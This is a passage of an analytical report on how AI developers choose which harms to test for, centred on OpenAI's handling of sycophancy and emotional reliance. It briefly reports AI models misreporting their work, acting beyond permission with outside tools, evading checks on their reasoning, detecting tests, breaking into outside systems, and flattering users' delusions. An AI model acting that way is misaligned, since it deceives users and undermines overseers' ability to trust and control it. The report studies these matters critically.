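Unlike a nurse who sends a patient home, an evaluator who drops a test doesn't see the people it would have protected. Those people don't complain, because they don't know that anyone considered the test. Dropping a test also doesn't create a visible queue that journalists can report on, as rationing in public services usually does. If scarcity leads to neglect even where workers have to face the people they turn away, it could easily do more damage in safety testing.

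One exception is a participant in Ren and colleagues' study who worked on a psychological therapy chatbot. His team offered to talk face to face with users who showed signs of distress during testing, and arranged for a counsellor to follow up, because those users were helping the company test its system. This is much closer to social work than to benchmarking, and it gave the team information about harm that no set of test questions would have provided.

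Evaluators do meet product developers every day. Developers resemble clients in that staff have to decide which of them to spend time on. But workers in a public office generally have more power than their clients, who usually can't refuse to deal with the office if they are applying for welfare. Product developers can often ignore the ethics team, and so often have more power than it does. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* quotes a director at a company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, and that small teams couldn't keep auditing every product.

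A caseworker has a public mandate to apply the law, and a family she turns down can usually appeal. An evaluator at a private company applies company policy, and there is no appeals office for people who think their kind of injury should have been tested for. Calling evaluators bureaucrats therefore shouldn't imply that they have the same legitimacy.

The most damaging objection is that managers can overrule evaluators or reorganise them. Ren and colleagues describe testers who found that they could pause the sensors behind an AI weather forecasting system. Furious managers ordered them to stop the attacks. An intern in the 2023 interviews had three bosses in three months, and reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to do their work. Many red-teamers also lack secure jobs. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) finds that precarious contracts make it difficult to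 keep their workplaces safe, as do non-disclosure agreements that may stop people discussing their experiences. A teacher with a permanent post and a union can resist managers at less risk.

*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* discusses the claim that managers in public services have ended front-line discretion through procedures, budgets and surveillance, and credits Lipsky with a robust challenge to the assumptions behind it. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, distinguishes the discretion that rules grant from the discretion that workers use. Evaluators may use a good deal of discretion even when the rules grant them little.

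The analogy between safety teams and street-level bureaucracies works best for tests that nobody proposes, because a manager has no chance to reject them. A tester with four days left can decide not to suggest a study of lonely users without involving an executive. If an executive instead stops an attack that has already succeeded, the company's interests explain the result better than the tester's routines do. Even the early omissions may not be entirely free choices, since a tester who remembers what happened to the last awkward finding may avoid looking for another.

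### What the account predicts

Suppose two safety teams at the same developer get the same model, policy and ten days for testing. If the company's ranking of severe risks, the available measures of harm, or commercial interests determine what gets tested, both teams should test much the same things. But if the teams' own discretion matters, their choices should differ. One team may include a former nurse who worries about medication errors, while the other has a set of bias questions left over from its last project.

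*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* provides some support, finding that whether anyone dealt with an issue depended partly on personal interests, relationships between colleagues and internal politics. One employee would find out in advance who on a product team had the most influence, and make sure that person was in the room. In the 2022 workshops, a product manager said that team members' perspectives largely guided which problems they identified.

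Neither study isolates the effect of staff discretion. The workshop teams worked at three different companies and on different products, and a fraud detector needs different checks from a chatbot. A developer could run a better test cheaply by asking five of its teams to list their testing priorities for the same model independently, then counting how many harms appear on all five lists. If the lists were nearly identical, staff discretion would explain little about which risks get tested.

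Outsiders can look for weaker evidence of staff discretion in system cards. OpenAI has released many models since it set its five criteria for tracked risks. If tests for harms outside the tracked categories appeared in some cards but not others while the policy stayed the same, discretion could be the reason, but so could differences between the models or changes in what OpenAI chose to publish. Testing should vary less for tracked risks, because the framework requires it. Staff can still choose details such as how hard to push the model, but they can't skip the subject.

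The theory also suggests that hiring more testers will help less than a manager would hope, because a more capable model brings new things to test. Deng and colleagues found that staffing had improved somewhat in the most recent studies, with more dedicated roles, but practitioners still reported being far outnumbered by the people developing the products. This fits the prediction, but it would also be true if companies had hired too few people and then stopped hiring.

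Discretion should be easiest to see when workers have spare time. In Pokharel and colleagues' model, a caseworker has a limited budget for departing from the standard rule, because housing is scarce and managers are watching. She should depart from the rule only if the benefit is larger than the value of keeping that option for later. In records from St. Louis, caseworkers used more discretion to place people in scarce housing just after other residents had left it. They also used more on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that timing.

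The same reasoning can be applied to a safety team that has a fixed list of required tests and capacity for one extra study across two releases. The numbers here are invented. At each release, an extra study has a 50% chance of achieving nothing and a 50% chance of preventing 10 injuries on average. Saving the study for the second release would therefore prevent an average of 5 injuries, so the team should use it on the first release only if it expects to prevent more than 5.

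If every useful study would prevent between 8 and 12 injuries, the team should run the first one it can. But suppose nine out of ten useful studies would prevent only 2 injuries each, and the tenth would prevent 82. The average is still 10, so waiting is still worth 5 prevented injuries. That is more than 2, so the team should now skip a 2-injury study at the first release and wait for a chance at the 82-injury study at the second. A careful team could therefore leave a moderate harm untested even though it had time to test for it.

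If safety staff behave like this, they should run tests outside the official list mostly when they have slack, such as after a launch or at the start of a budget year. A developer could check this against its own calendars. The model depends on people being able to tell in advance how much good a study would do, which is difficult with a harm that nobody has tested for yet.

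## How commercial, reputational and legal incentives steer testing

Safety staff can propose tests, but their employer sets their deadlines and budgets and decides what to publish. If the company pays only for tests that serve its own interests, it may neglect a harm it knows how to measure.

### What ten interviewees said

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 about why developers do or don't test for social harms. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes. The interviewers showed participants charts of the reporting trends, asked what might be causing those trends, and spent most of the time on obstacles to testing and reporting.

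An interviewee who works on model design at an American company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Bias, the interviewee said, got reasonable attention but wasn't a priority, and in the current political climate it was "something we downplay". An evaluator at another American company cited compliance and reducing the company's exposure to risk as reasons for testing. Someone who develops evaluations at a company in Canada said the environment has become such a touchy subject that companies report nothing about it.

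Others blamed practical obstacles. An evaluator at a French company said designing new frameworks takes an enormous amount of time, and someone at a non-profit said there weren't enough researchers to do the work. Environmental impact also depends on where a data centre gets its power, and some firms that rent out computing power won't reveal even the data centre's zip code. These obstacles are real, but a large company could hire more researchers if the results mattered to it, so a staff shortage may reflect its priorities.

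Ten interviewees are too few to represent an industry. The researchers found them through their own professional contacts and those people's contacts, and at least three didn't work for a developer. The interview guide also listed legal risk and harm to reputation as examples of barriers, which may have prompted interviewees to mention them. Some of the answers explain why companies don't publish results rather than why they don't run tests. But the remark about adoption, business metrics and regulation does concern running tests, and an employee has little to gain from admitting it.

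### What customers ask for

A bank that puts a chatbot on its website will want to know whether the chatbot insults customers or leaks their account details, but it has much less reason to ask what the developer paid its content moderators. If developers test what buyers ask about, they are likely to neglect harms to people who aren't buying anything.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that developers who pass rigorous outside checks could win contracts with governments and regulated industries. It points to consumer products, where manufacturers pay for safety certification if shoppers avoid goods without it. Some insurers now refuse to cover harms involving AI at all, and insurers might offer better terms for independently assessed models. These are predictions, and the paper doesn't measure how many sales a good safety result brings in today.

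Sometimes the customer's interest and the public's interest coincide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that when OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra that November, it said the model's slides and spreadsheets followed the user's directions more closely. It also said the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. An AI agent that ignores its instructions is both a worse product and more dangerous, so a developer has a commercial reason to test whether its agents follow instructions.

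The two interests can also diverge when the customer is the person harmed. Someone becoming dependent on a chatbot looks much like a very satisfied customer in the company's usage figures, and neither is likely to ask for a test.

### Fear of embarrassment

One university interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that companies concentrate on toxic content because they worry about their reputations and their risk management already covers it. In this person's view, bias and unequal performance have less to do with reputation. The American model designer agreed that sensitive content gets very intensive testing, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers also report on it more than on any other social harm.

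However, an interviewee at a start-up explained the same pattern differently, saying that people know more about sensitive content and that it is easier to define and measure once you have settled on a cultural background. We would expect many tests for toxic language under either explanation, so their popularity can't show which one is right.

Fear of embarrassment seems to lead developers to test for toxic content but stay silent about environmental impact, probably because outsiders can find toxic content without the company's help. Any user can post a screenshot of a racist reply, so the developer would rather find the fault first. Outsiders can't easily work out how much electricity a training run used, so a developer that doesn't disclose it may never be asked about it.

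The low reporting on moderators' working conditions also fits this pattern, but bias fits less well. Academics regularly test models for bias, which should give developers a strong reason to test for it first. The interviewee's remark about the political climate may explain the exception. If a company expects criticism for working on bias as well as for having a biased model, it is less clear that testing protects its reputation.

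Alarming test results can be good publicity for a developer. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht argues that incentives favour dramatic tests of what a model can do. A finding that a model could help with a cyberattack implies that it is very good with computers, which customers and investors like to hear. Developers can encourage such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in a system card. Leicht adds that a frightening behaviour makes almost as good a headline if it occurs in 1% of trials as in 50%, so evaluators get little credit for carefully measuring how often it happens.

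This is Leicht's opinion, not backed by a count of tests, but it suggests that concern for severe risks and concern for sales can lead developers to choose the same tests. When OpenAI listed the software flaws that GPT-6 Cyber had found, it was both justifying a danger rating and describing what the product could do for a security team, whereas a developer can't advertise a model by showing that it stereotypes Romanians.

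### Legal exposure

Lawyers suing a company can often demand its internal documents. If a developer studies whether its chatbot harms lonely users, finds that it does, and changes nothing, the study could help prove that the company knew about the harm. A developer that never ran the study can say it didn't know, so a cautious lawyer might advise against commissioning one.

The law can also push developers towards testing, because a company that never looked for an obvious danger may appear careless. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that independent assessments can help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. Courts have not yet settled what reasonable care means for the most advanced AI systems, so a developer can't be sure whether a study would help or hurt its defence.

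The evidence that developers avoid tests for legal reasons is thin. Reuel and colleagues note that companies have been slower to adopt standard descriptions of their training data than model cards, and think this is probably because the companies may have used some of the data unlawfully. That is reluctance to disclose what a company already knows, rather than to run tests. None of the interviewees they quote describes dropping a test for fear of a lawsuit, even though the interviewers suggested legal risk as a possible barrier.

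California's suit against OpenAI, which no court has yet decided, could weaken or strengthen developers' incentive to monitor for harm. If a company's own incident records become the main evidence against it, other developers may keep fewer such records. If a court instead penalises a failure to monitor, developers will have a reason to monitor more closely.

Regulation may already be affecting staffing. Donig, in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, tracked jobs in what the technology industry calls responsible tech. Ethics roles, such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles in compliance and regulation grew to 66%. Donig adds that the remaining ethics jobs are increasingly temporary advisory contracts with no power over how companies build their systems.

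Donig doesn't explain how she counted the jobs, and the share of ethics jobs could fall without their number falling. But their number would have fallen unless the total number of jobs grew more than sevenfold. People hired for compliance will mostly test for what the rules cover. If the figures are roughly right, many of the staff who might have raised harms that no law covers are gone.

### Competition over release dates

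A slow test costs more if a competitor is about to launch. Suppose two developers have similar models ready, and each is considering a four-week study of how its model affects users. Each values the findings at $200 million. But for every week one company launches ahead of the other, it takes $100 million in sales from its rival. The table shows what Developer A gains or loses, in millions of dollars (all figures are invented).

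| | B runs the study | B skips the study |
|---|---|---|
| A runs the study | +200 | −200 |
| A skips the study | +400 | 0 |

Developer A does better by skipping the study whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both skip it and gain nothing. Each would be $200 million better off if both ran it. An automated test that takes one day costs only about $14 million in lost sales, so both companies may well run that. Competition therefore leads companies to drop slow tests first, and studies of gradual harm to users are among the slowest.

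There is better evidence that this pressure exists than that it has shortened any particular test. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026, says that OpenAI has used its annual developer conference to launch models and services, and that it competes with Anthropic for software developers. Bloomberg reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Neither article says that OpenAI cut a test short to meet a release date.

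Outside evaluators get little time with a model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* contrasts this with the months it takes to certify an aircraft. Competition may not be the only cause, since a company with no competitors would also want to start earning money from a finished model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both called on the industry to slow down. Two companies facing the choices in the table above would have good reason to do so, because each would then have time for the slow study. A company in the lead might also call for a slowdown to keep its rivals from catching up.

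### Two kinds of developer

Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two reasons why a developer might take safety measures. The first applies to what it calls a "rushed reasonable developer", a company that cares about the right risks but can't slow down much, perhaps because it thinks it would be disastrous for a rival to take its place. Such a company spends its limited safety budget on the measures that reduce the most risk per unit spent.

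The other kind of developer acts in response to pressure, such as complaints from employees, a new regulation or public anger. It then picks the measures that satisfy those people most cheaply, which may not make anyone safer.

Redwood Research discusses safety measures in general, but the distinction applies to tests too. In this invented example, a developer has nine weeks and four possible tests.

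| Test | Weeks | Injuries prevented | Outside approval gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Political slant | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Cyberattack exercise | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Study of dependence | 5 | 15 | 1 |

The reasonable developer runs the cyberattack exercise and the study of dependence, which take all nine weeks and prevent 35 injuries. The developer under pressure also runs the cyberattack exercise, but replaces the study of dependence with the other two tests. It gains 26 points of approval, prevents 23 injuries and finishes two weeks early.

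Both companies run the cyberattack exercise, so an outsider can't use it to tell which kind of company each one is. Whether a company studies dependence is better evidence, but a reasonable developer might skip that study after concluding that dependence does little harm.

Three more weeks would give the pressured developer time for all four tests. But the study of dependence would earn it only one more point of approval, and the developer would probably rather launch five weeks sooner. This is why Redwood Research warns against treating such a company as if it had a general safety budget that outsiders could try to increase. Outsiders would do better to demand a specific measure, and they are more likely to get one that is easy to explain and verify. The difficulties of running a study of dependence also make it hard to demand.

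Employees may get better results than the public. If valuable staff threaten to leave, the company may agree to changes up to a certain cost and let them choose which ones. They know enough to choose well and can see whether the company keeps its word. Outside assessors are in a weaker position because they have to focus on dangers whose importance they can justify to their own audience, and the company will then focus on those dangers too. Redwood Research expects real developers to face both kinds of pressure.

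### Whether funding shapes what outsiders test

Outside evaluators who need a developer's permission to test one unreleased model will need it again for the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers also have considerable control over the contracts, so evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access, even if the developer never threatens them.

Payments from AI companies could have a similar effect. The paper compares them with payments in financial auditing, where scandals such as Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of depending on a few large clients. Auditors who compete for a company's business may approve whatever it gives them.

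Evaluators who get non-public information from developers mostly test for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, and for deception by the model, while evaluators without it cover a much wider range of risks. One possible reason is that developers prefer to give access to people who study dangers the company already talks about.

Other reasons are more innocent. Testing a chatbot for stereotypes requires no special access, so testers don't need to ask for it. Leicht also notes that safety-minded donors paid for tests of future dangers because the commercial market wouldn't, and that this money kept evaluators going in the early years. Those donors may have had more influence than developers over what was tested.

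Donors also create a conflict of interest. Leicht observes that some of them fund both evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for more evaluations, and that opponents can easily accuse these groups of trying to create work for their friends. Evaluators might be tempted to reassure the public if developers fund them and to alarm it if these donors do. Neither source of funding gives them much reason to study moderators' pay.

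Nobody has yet shown how large these effects are. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressures that evaluators may feel but documents no case of anyone softening a finding. Several of its authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the contracts first-hand but could also benefit from a larger market for audits. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced funding links that show who could influence an evaluator, but not whether anyone has. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing reports on the same model from evaluators who do and don't take developers' money.

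### Releases that tests have stopped

Developers don't test only to reassure people, because a test can also stop a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. That was the day before its developer conference, a very bad time for sales.

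Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in the interview Mint carried. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press on with a task without asking permission, sometimes by using outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it was better at finishing long tasks, and OpenAI had made progress on what it calls "model laziness". Jain described a trade-off, since a model that never oversteps its instructions may also give up whenever it meets an obstacle.

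Neither fault falls within the three areas OpenAI tracks in its *Preparedness Framework*. The company introduced a new set of alignment tests with the previous model, and OpenAI's *safety overview gpt 6 astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. So a result outside the tracked areas can stop a release at OpenAI, though the company doesn't promise this in the framework.

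Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept to an informal standard. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. According to its system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. That sounds related to the dishonesty that helped to stop GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have decided to tolerate more of it.

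The incentive explanation can account for the shelving of GPT-6.1 after the fact. An agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work harms paying customers, and OpenAI had just had a summer of news coverage about its agents breaking into other organisations' systems. But if the theory can explain a launch and a cancelled launch equally well, neither event is much evidence for it. A release stopped over a harm that customers don't notice and journalists haven't covered would be much harder to explain this way. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is good evidence against the cruder view that developers always put the launch date first, though Mint calls it a rare case.

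OpenAI has made other costly decisions on safety grounds. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said that only a group of testers would at first get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, which many customers would presumably have paid for. In September it paused training of its most capable models and, according to Bloomberg, resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

The system card for GPT-6.2 also contains unfavorable results that a developer interested only in good news would be unlikely to test for, let alone publish. In some tests, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading checks on its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

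In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Redwood Research's reasonable developer might do the same, reasoning that a pause achieves little if less careful companies carry on. A critic could answer that the pledge mattered most when the race was close, and that the new version no longer requires a pause in that situation.

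The change openly makes competition a factor in how Anthropic responds to a dangerous result, but its effect on testing is harder to predict. A company that has promised to pause after a bad result has a reason to avoid the tests most likely to produce one. Without the promise, it can run those tests with less risk of delay, but it also has less need for the results.

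## Comparing the explanations: emotional harm to chatbot users

Emotional harm to chatbot users is a useful case for comparing the four explanations because OpenAI published dated documents at almost every stage. The company described the risk in August 2024, released a model that was worryingly flattering to users in April 2025, and added emotional reliance to its standard tests that October.

### What OpenAI knew before April 2025

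OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, included a short section on emotional reliance. During early testing, some users had talked to the model as if they had a bond with it, using phrases such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign, but it also thought that people who socialised with the model might need less human company. The section said that OpenAI intended to study the subject further, but it contained no test or score.

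The same card also describes a study of persuasion, which OpenAI tracked at the time as a severe risk. More than 3,800 people took part, all from US states without a close Senate race. Some listened to political audio clips, and others had conversations with either the AI or a person. Conversations with the AI shifted opinion 65% as much as conversations with a person. Researchers surveyed the participants again a week later.

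In 2024, OpenAI could already recruit thousands of volunteers, compare its model with humans and follow up with the volunteers a week later. A week is too short to show dependence, and unhealthy attachment is harder to define than preference for a political party. But the company could easily have run a first study of emotional reliance.

OpenAI did start some research, working with the MIT Media Lab in March 2025 on *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The accompanying paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at how human-like chatbots might affect their users, with a focus on ChatGPT's voice mode. None of this work affected whether a model could be released. In May 2025, OpenAI said its research on emotional reliance hadn't "yet become part of the deployment process".

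### The April update and its withdrawal

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault that lasted a few days could reach many people.

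OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model. It had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that using these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The automated tests run before launch generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy,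 although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It launched the new version on the basis of the good test results despite the testers' vague unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

At that time, most of the safety tests that could block a launch were about harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to follow progress than to stop releases. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or the testers' impressions. That goes further than its *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks only risks the company can measure.

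### Lawsuits, inquiries and new tests

OpenAI had a sycophancy test by the time it released GPT-5 that August. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4o scores 0.145 on this test and GPT-5's main chat model scores 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, so the model could have improved partly by learning what the graders score well. However, early measurements on real conversations also showed that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

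There was still no test for emotional dependence. OpenAI wrote that such problems were "particularly challenging to measure", partly because they seemed rare. It said it was consulting clinicians about definitions and methods.

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI in California, blaming ChatGPT for his death. He died about two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update can't have caused his death. On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" and admitted that the model's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

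On 11 September, the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and teenagers before and after release. It also asked how they make money from user engagement. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

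OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. On 27 October, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

### How many people the percentages describe

The October announcement also included estimates of how often users show signs of distress. The numbers of people in the last column are based on 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, a figure that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave earlier that month.

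| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The message figure for suicide includes implicit signs, but the user figure doesn't.

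To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used an automated system to find matching conversations in real traffic. When an event is rare, even an accurate system can produce many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are unhealthily attached to ChatGPT. A system that catches 700 of them and wrongly flags 0.08% of everyone else would flag about 1,500 users per million. That matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, but more than half of the flagged users would not be unhealthily attached. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives, but it doesn't publish the error rates, and it warns that the estimates may change materially.

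The figures are based on what people type, so they can't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many of these users would presumably have been unhappy anyway. But the figures weaken the argument that emotional dependence is hard to study because it is rare. At a rate of 0.15%, a random sample of 100,000 users would include about 150 people with signs of it, and OpenAI has the conversations of hundreds of millions of users.

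### What the new tests measure

The first version of the new tests used more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject, with an AI model grading the replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of replies complying with OpenAI's policies rose from 0.507 for the August version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October version on emotional reliance, and from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health. The tests didn't exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran it through them later.

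These scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to do poorly. When clinicians judged 507 replies to difficult conversations about emotional reliance, they found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. That result is much less dramatic, though GPT-4o is older than the model used for comparison in the tests. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across subjects.

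OpenAI has kept testing. Its system card for GPT-5.1 lists both new tests as part of the safety review before release. By spring 2026, OpenAI was also using a harder version in which another AI plays a troubled user and responds to the model's replies. This version could catch the failures in long conversations that OpenAI had admitted to the previous August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the results as largely comparable with its predecessor's, with a decline on emotional reliance that wasn't statistically significant. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. It also included separate tests of how the model treats users under 18, one of them on emotional reliance.

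The newer tests report the percentage of the model's messages that follow policy, which can hide how many conversations contain a harmful one. If a model sends 50 messages in every conversation, and one of them encourages the user to drop their friends, it will score 98% even though every conversation included that advice. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi saw no improvement in that model's results and complained that the tests measure only whether the model violated a policy. Such tests would miss a model that follows every policy but still leaves its users lonelier.

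There is much less public evidence about other developers. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies use human participants, but they are about misuse and changed beliefs, not attachment. In its orders to companies, the FTC asked "what steps, if any" they had taken to evaluate their chatbots as companions, which suggests that the agency couldn't tell from public documents. Anthropic didn't receive an order. Without comparable records from Google, Meta, Anthropic and the companion apps, the explanations can be checked only against OpenAI's history.

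### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When testing begins | What triggers it | Which measure the company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks first | Once the harm looks grave enough | Evidence of deaths or serious illness | One that catches the worst outcomes |
| Ease of measurement | Soon after a usable measure exists | A new method | One that gives a clear number cheaply |
| Staff discretion | At different times in different teams | A tester's interest or spare time | One the team already knows |
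| Incentives | After the harm becomes costly to the company | Publicity, a lawsuit or a regulator | One that reassures outsiders without hurting sales |

Ease of measurement is a poor explanation for when OpenAI began testing for emotional reliance. In October 2025, it tested for this by giving a model difficult conversations and having another model grade the replies, a method it already used for hateful and sexual content. It lacked a definition of unhealthy attachment, but it could have started asking clinicians for one in August 2024. The clinicians' disagreements suggest that the definition was the hard part, but OpenAI introduced the tests in October while they still disagreed.

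Incentives explain the timing better. OpenAI had a sycophancy test within about three months of an embarrassing public failure in April, and it announced the emotional reliance test two months after the Raine lawsuit. But the lawsuit can't have started the work on emotional reliance, because OpenAI was already consulting clinicians when it released GPT-5, 19 days before the suit. The lawsuit and the FTC's orders may have sped up that work. The April failure is more likely to have turned the research project into a release test, although the public documents don't mention any scandal that prompted the research itself.

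The priority for severe risks predicts much the same timing, because a teenager's death is both a legal threat and new evidence that the harm is grave, so the dates alone can't separate these two explanations. The order in which OpenAI addressed the harms fits severity quite well. It addressed acute self-harm first, then chose psychosis and mania because their symptoms tend to be intense and serious. Emotional reliance fits less well. OpenAI added it in the same month as psychosis and mania, even though it is usually less dangerous than the other harms and falls far short of the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's framework requires for a tracked risk.

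OpenAI's actions before the scandal are more revealing, because evidence of harm and outside pressure had not yet arrived together. The company had its own observations from 2024, its research from March 2025 and its testers' doubts, but none of these led to a release test. A company that responded mainly to evidence of harm might have acted on them, although it could reasonably have judged them too weak.

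Staff discretion explains part of the April failure. The expert testers chose what to look for, and some concentrated on tone. But the people deciding on the launch heard the testers' doubts and overruled them, which was a choice by the company rather than its front-line staff. Since October 2025, tests for emotional reliance have also appeared in the system cards for several quite different models. If individual teams were still deciding whether to run these tests, we would expect more system cards to lack them.

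Ease of measurement and incentives both predict the launch decision, because the user ratings were a clear number and measured whether customers liked the product. To separate the two explanations, we need a case in which a clear number counted against a launch, such as GPT-5.5 Instant. Its score for avoiding gore fell from 0.867 to 0.703 compared with the previous model, and its score for sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806. Both declines were statistically significant, and OpenAI still released the model, so a clear number evidently doesn't decide a launch by itself. OpenAI did apply an extra safeguard against graphic erotic content and further protections for users it believed to be under 18, and these may well have been enough.

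Ease of measurement explains the choice of test better than it explains the timing. Grading replies gives a score in time for a launch, but a study of users' friendships would not. Staff discretion predicts the same choice, since the format was familiar. Incentives do too, since a company can retrain a model until its replies pass and then publish the improvement. A company concerned only with severity would want to know what happens to the users. OpenAI's prevalence estimates are a step in that direction, but they cover only what appears in conversations.

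A combination of the explanations therefore fits best. Pressure on the company explains when release testing began, and ease of measurement explains why OpenAI tests the chatbot's replies rather than its effects on people. Severity explains which emotional harms it tested first.

### Two contrasts

Environmental impact is a useful comparison because developers used to report it and then mostly stopped, although they still knew how to calculate it. This counts against the explanation that developers test what is easiest to measure. If they prioritize severe risks, that could explain why they never showed much interest in environmental impact, but not why reporting declined, unless they had come to think the harm was less serious. Incentives fit better, since outsiders can't easily check a developer's electricity use and nothing like the April scandal has forced companies to disclose it. OpenAI's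 2024 system card for GPT-4o mentioned environmental harms once, in a list of possible effects on society, but discussed other examples instead. However, this evidence covers only reporting, and developers may still measure their energy use privately.

Sensitive content is the opposite case, since OpenAI tested for it before, during and after the sycophancy episode. Ease of measurement and incentives both predict this. According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI's models were scoring almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests, so the set was no longer very informative. OpenAI could have kept publishing those scores, but it built a harder set, on which its models did worse. A company that tested only what was convenient, or wanted only flattering results, probably would not have done this. Concern about severe harm, or the law, could explain the extra work for some categories, such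 as sexual content involving children.

The comparison with sensitive content also suggests why developers took so long to test for emotional harm. One hateful reply can embarrass a company, but emotional harm builds up over many replies that are each acceptable, so journalists had little to quote until April 2025, when the model began praising almost any idea its users had.

One case at one company can't show how developers in general choose their tests, and this case is biased towards the incentive explanation. It is well documented because it became a scandal. If a developer started testing for some other harm because its staff thought it was important, there would be no rollback, no lawsuit and probably no public explanation. OpenAI also wrote most of the documents itself, some of them while facing legal claims, so it may have left out reasons that would look bad in court. If the answers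 to the FTC's orders became public, researchers could make a fairer comparison by checking when each of the seven companies began testing, and whether any of them started before it had been sued or criticised.

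## Who should set the targets: developers or outsiders

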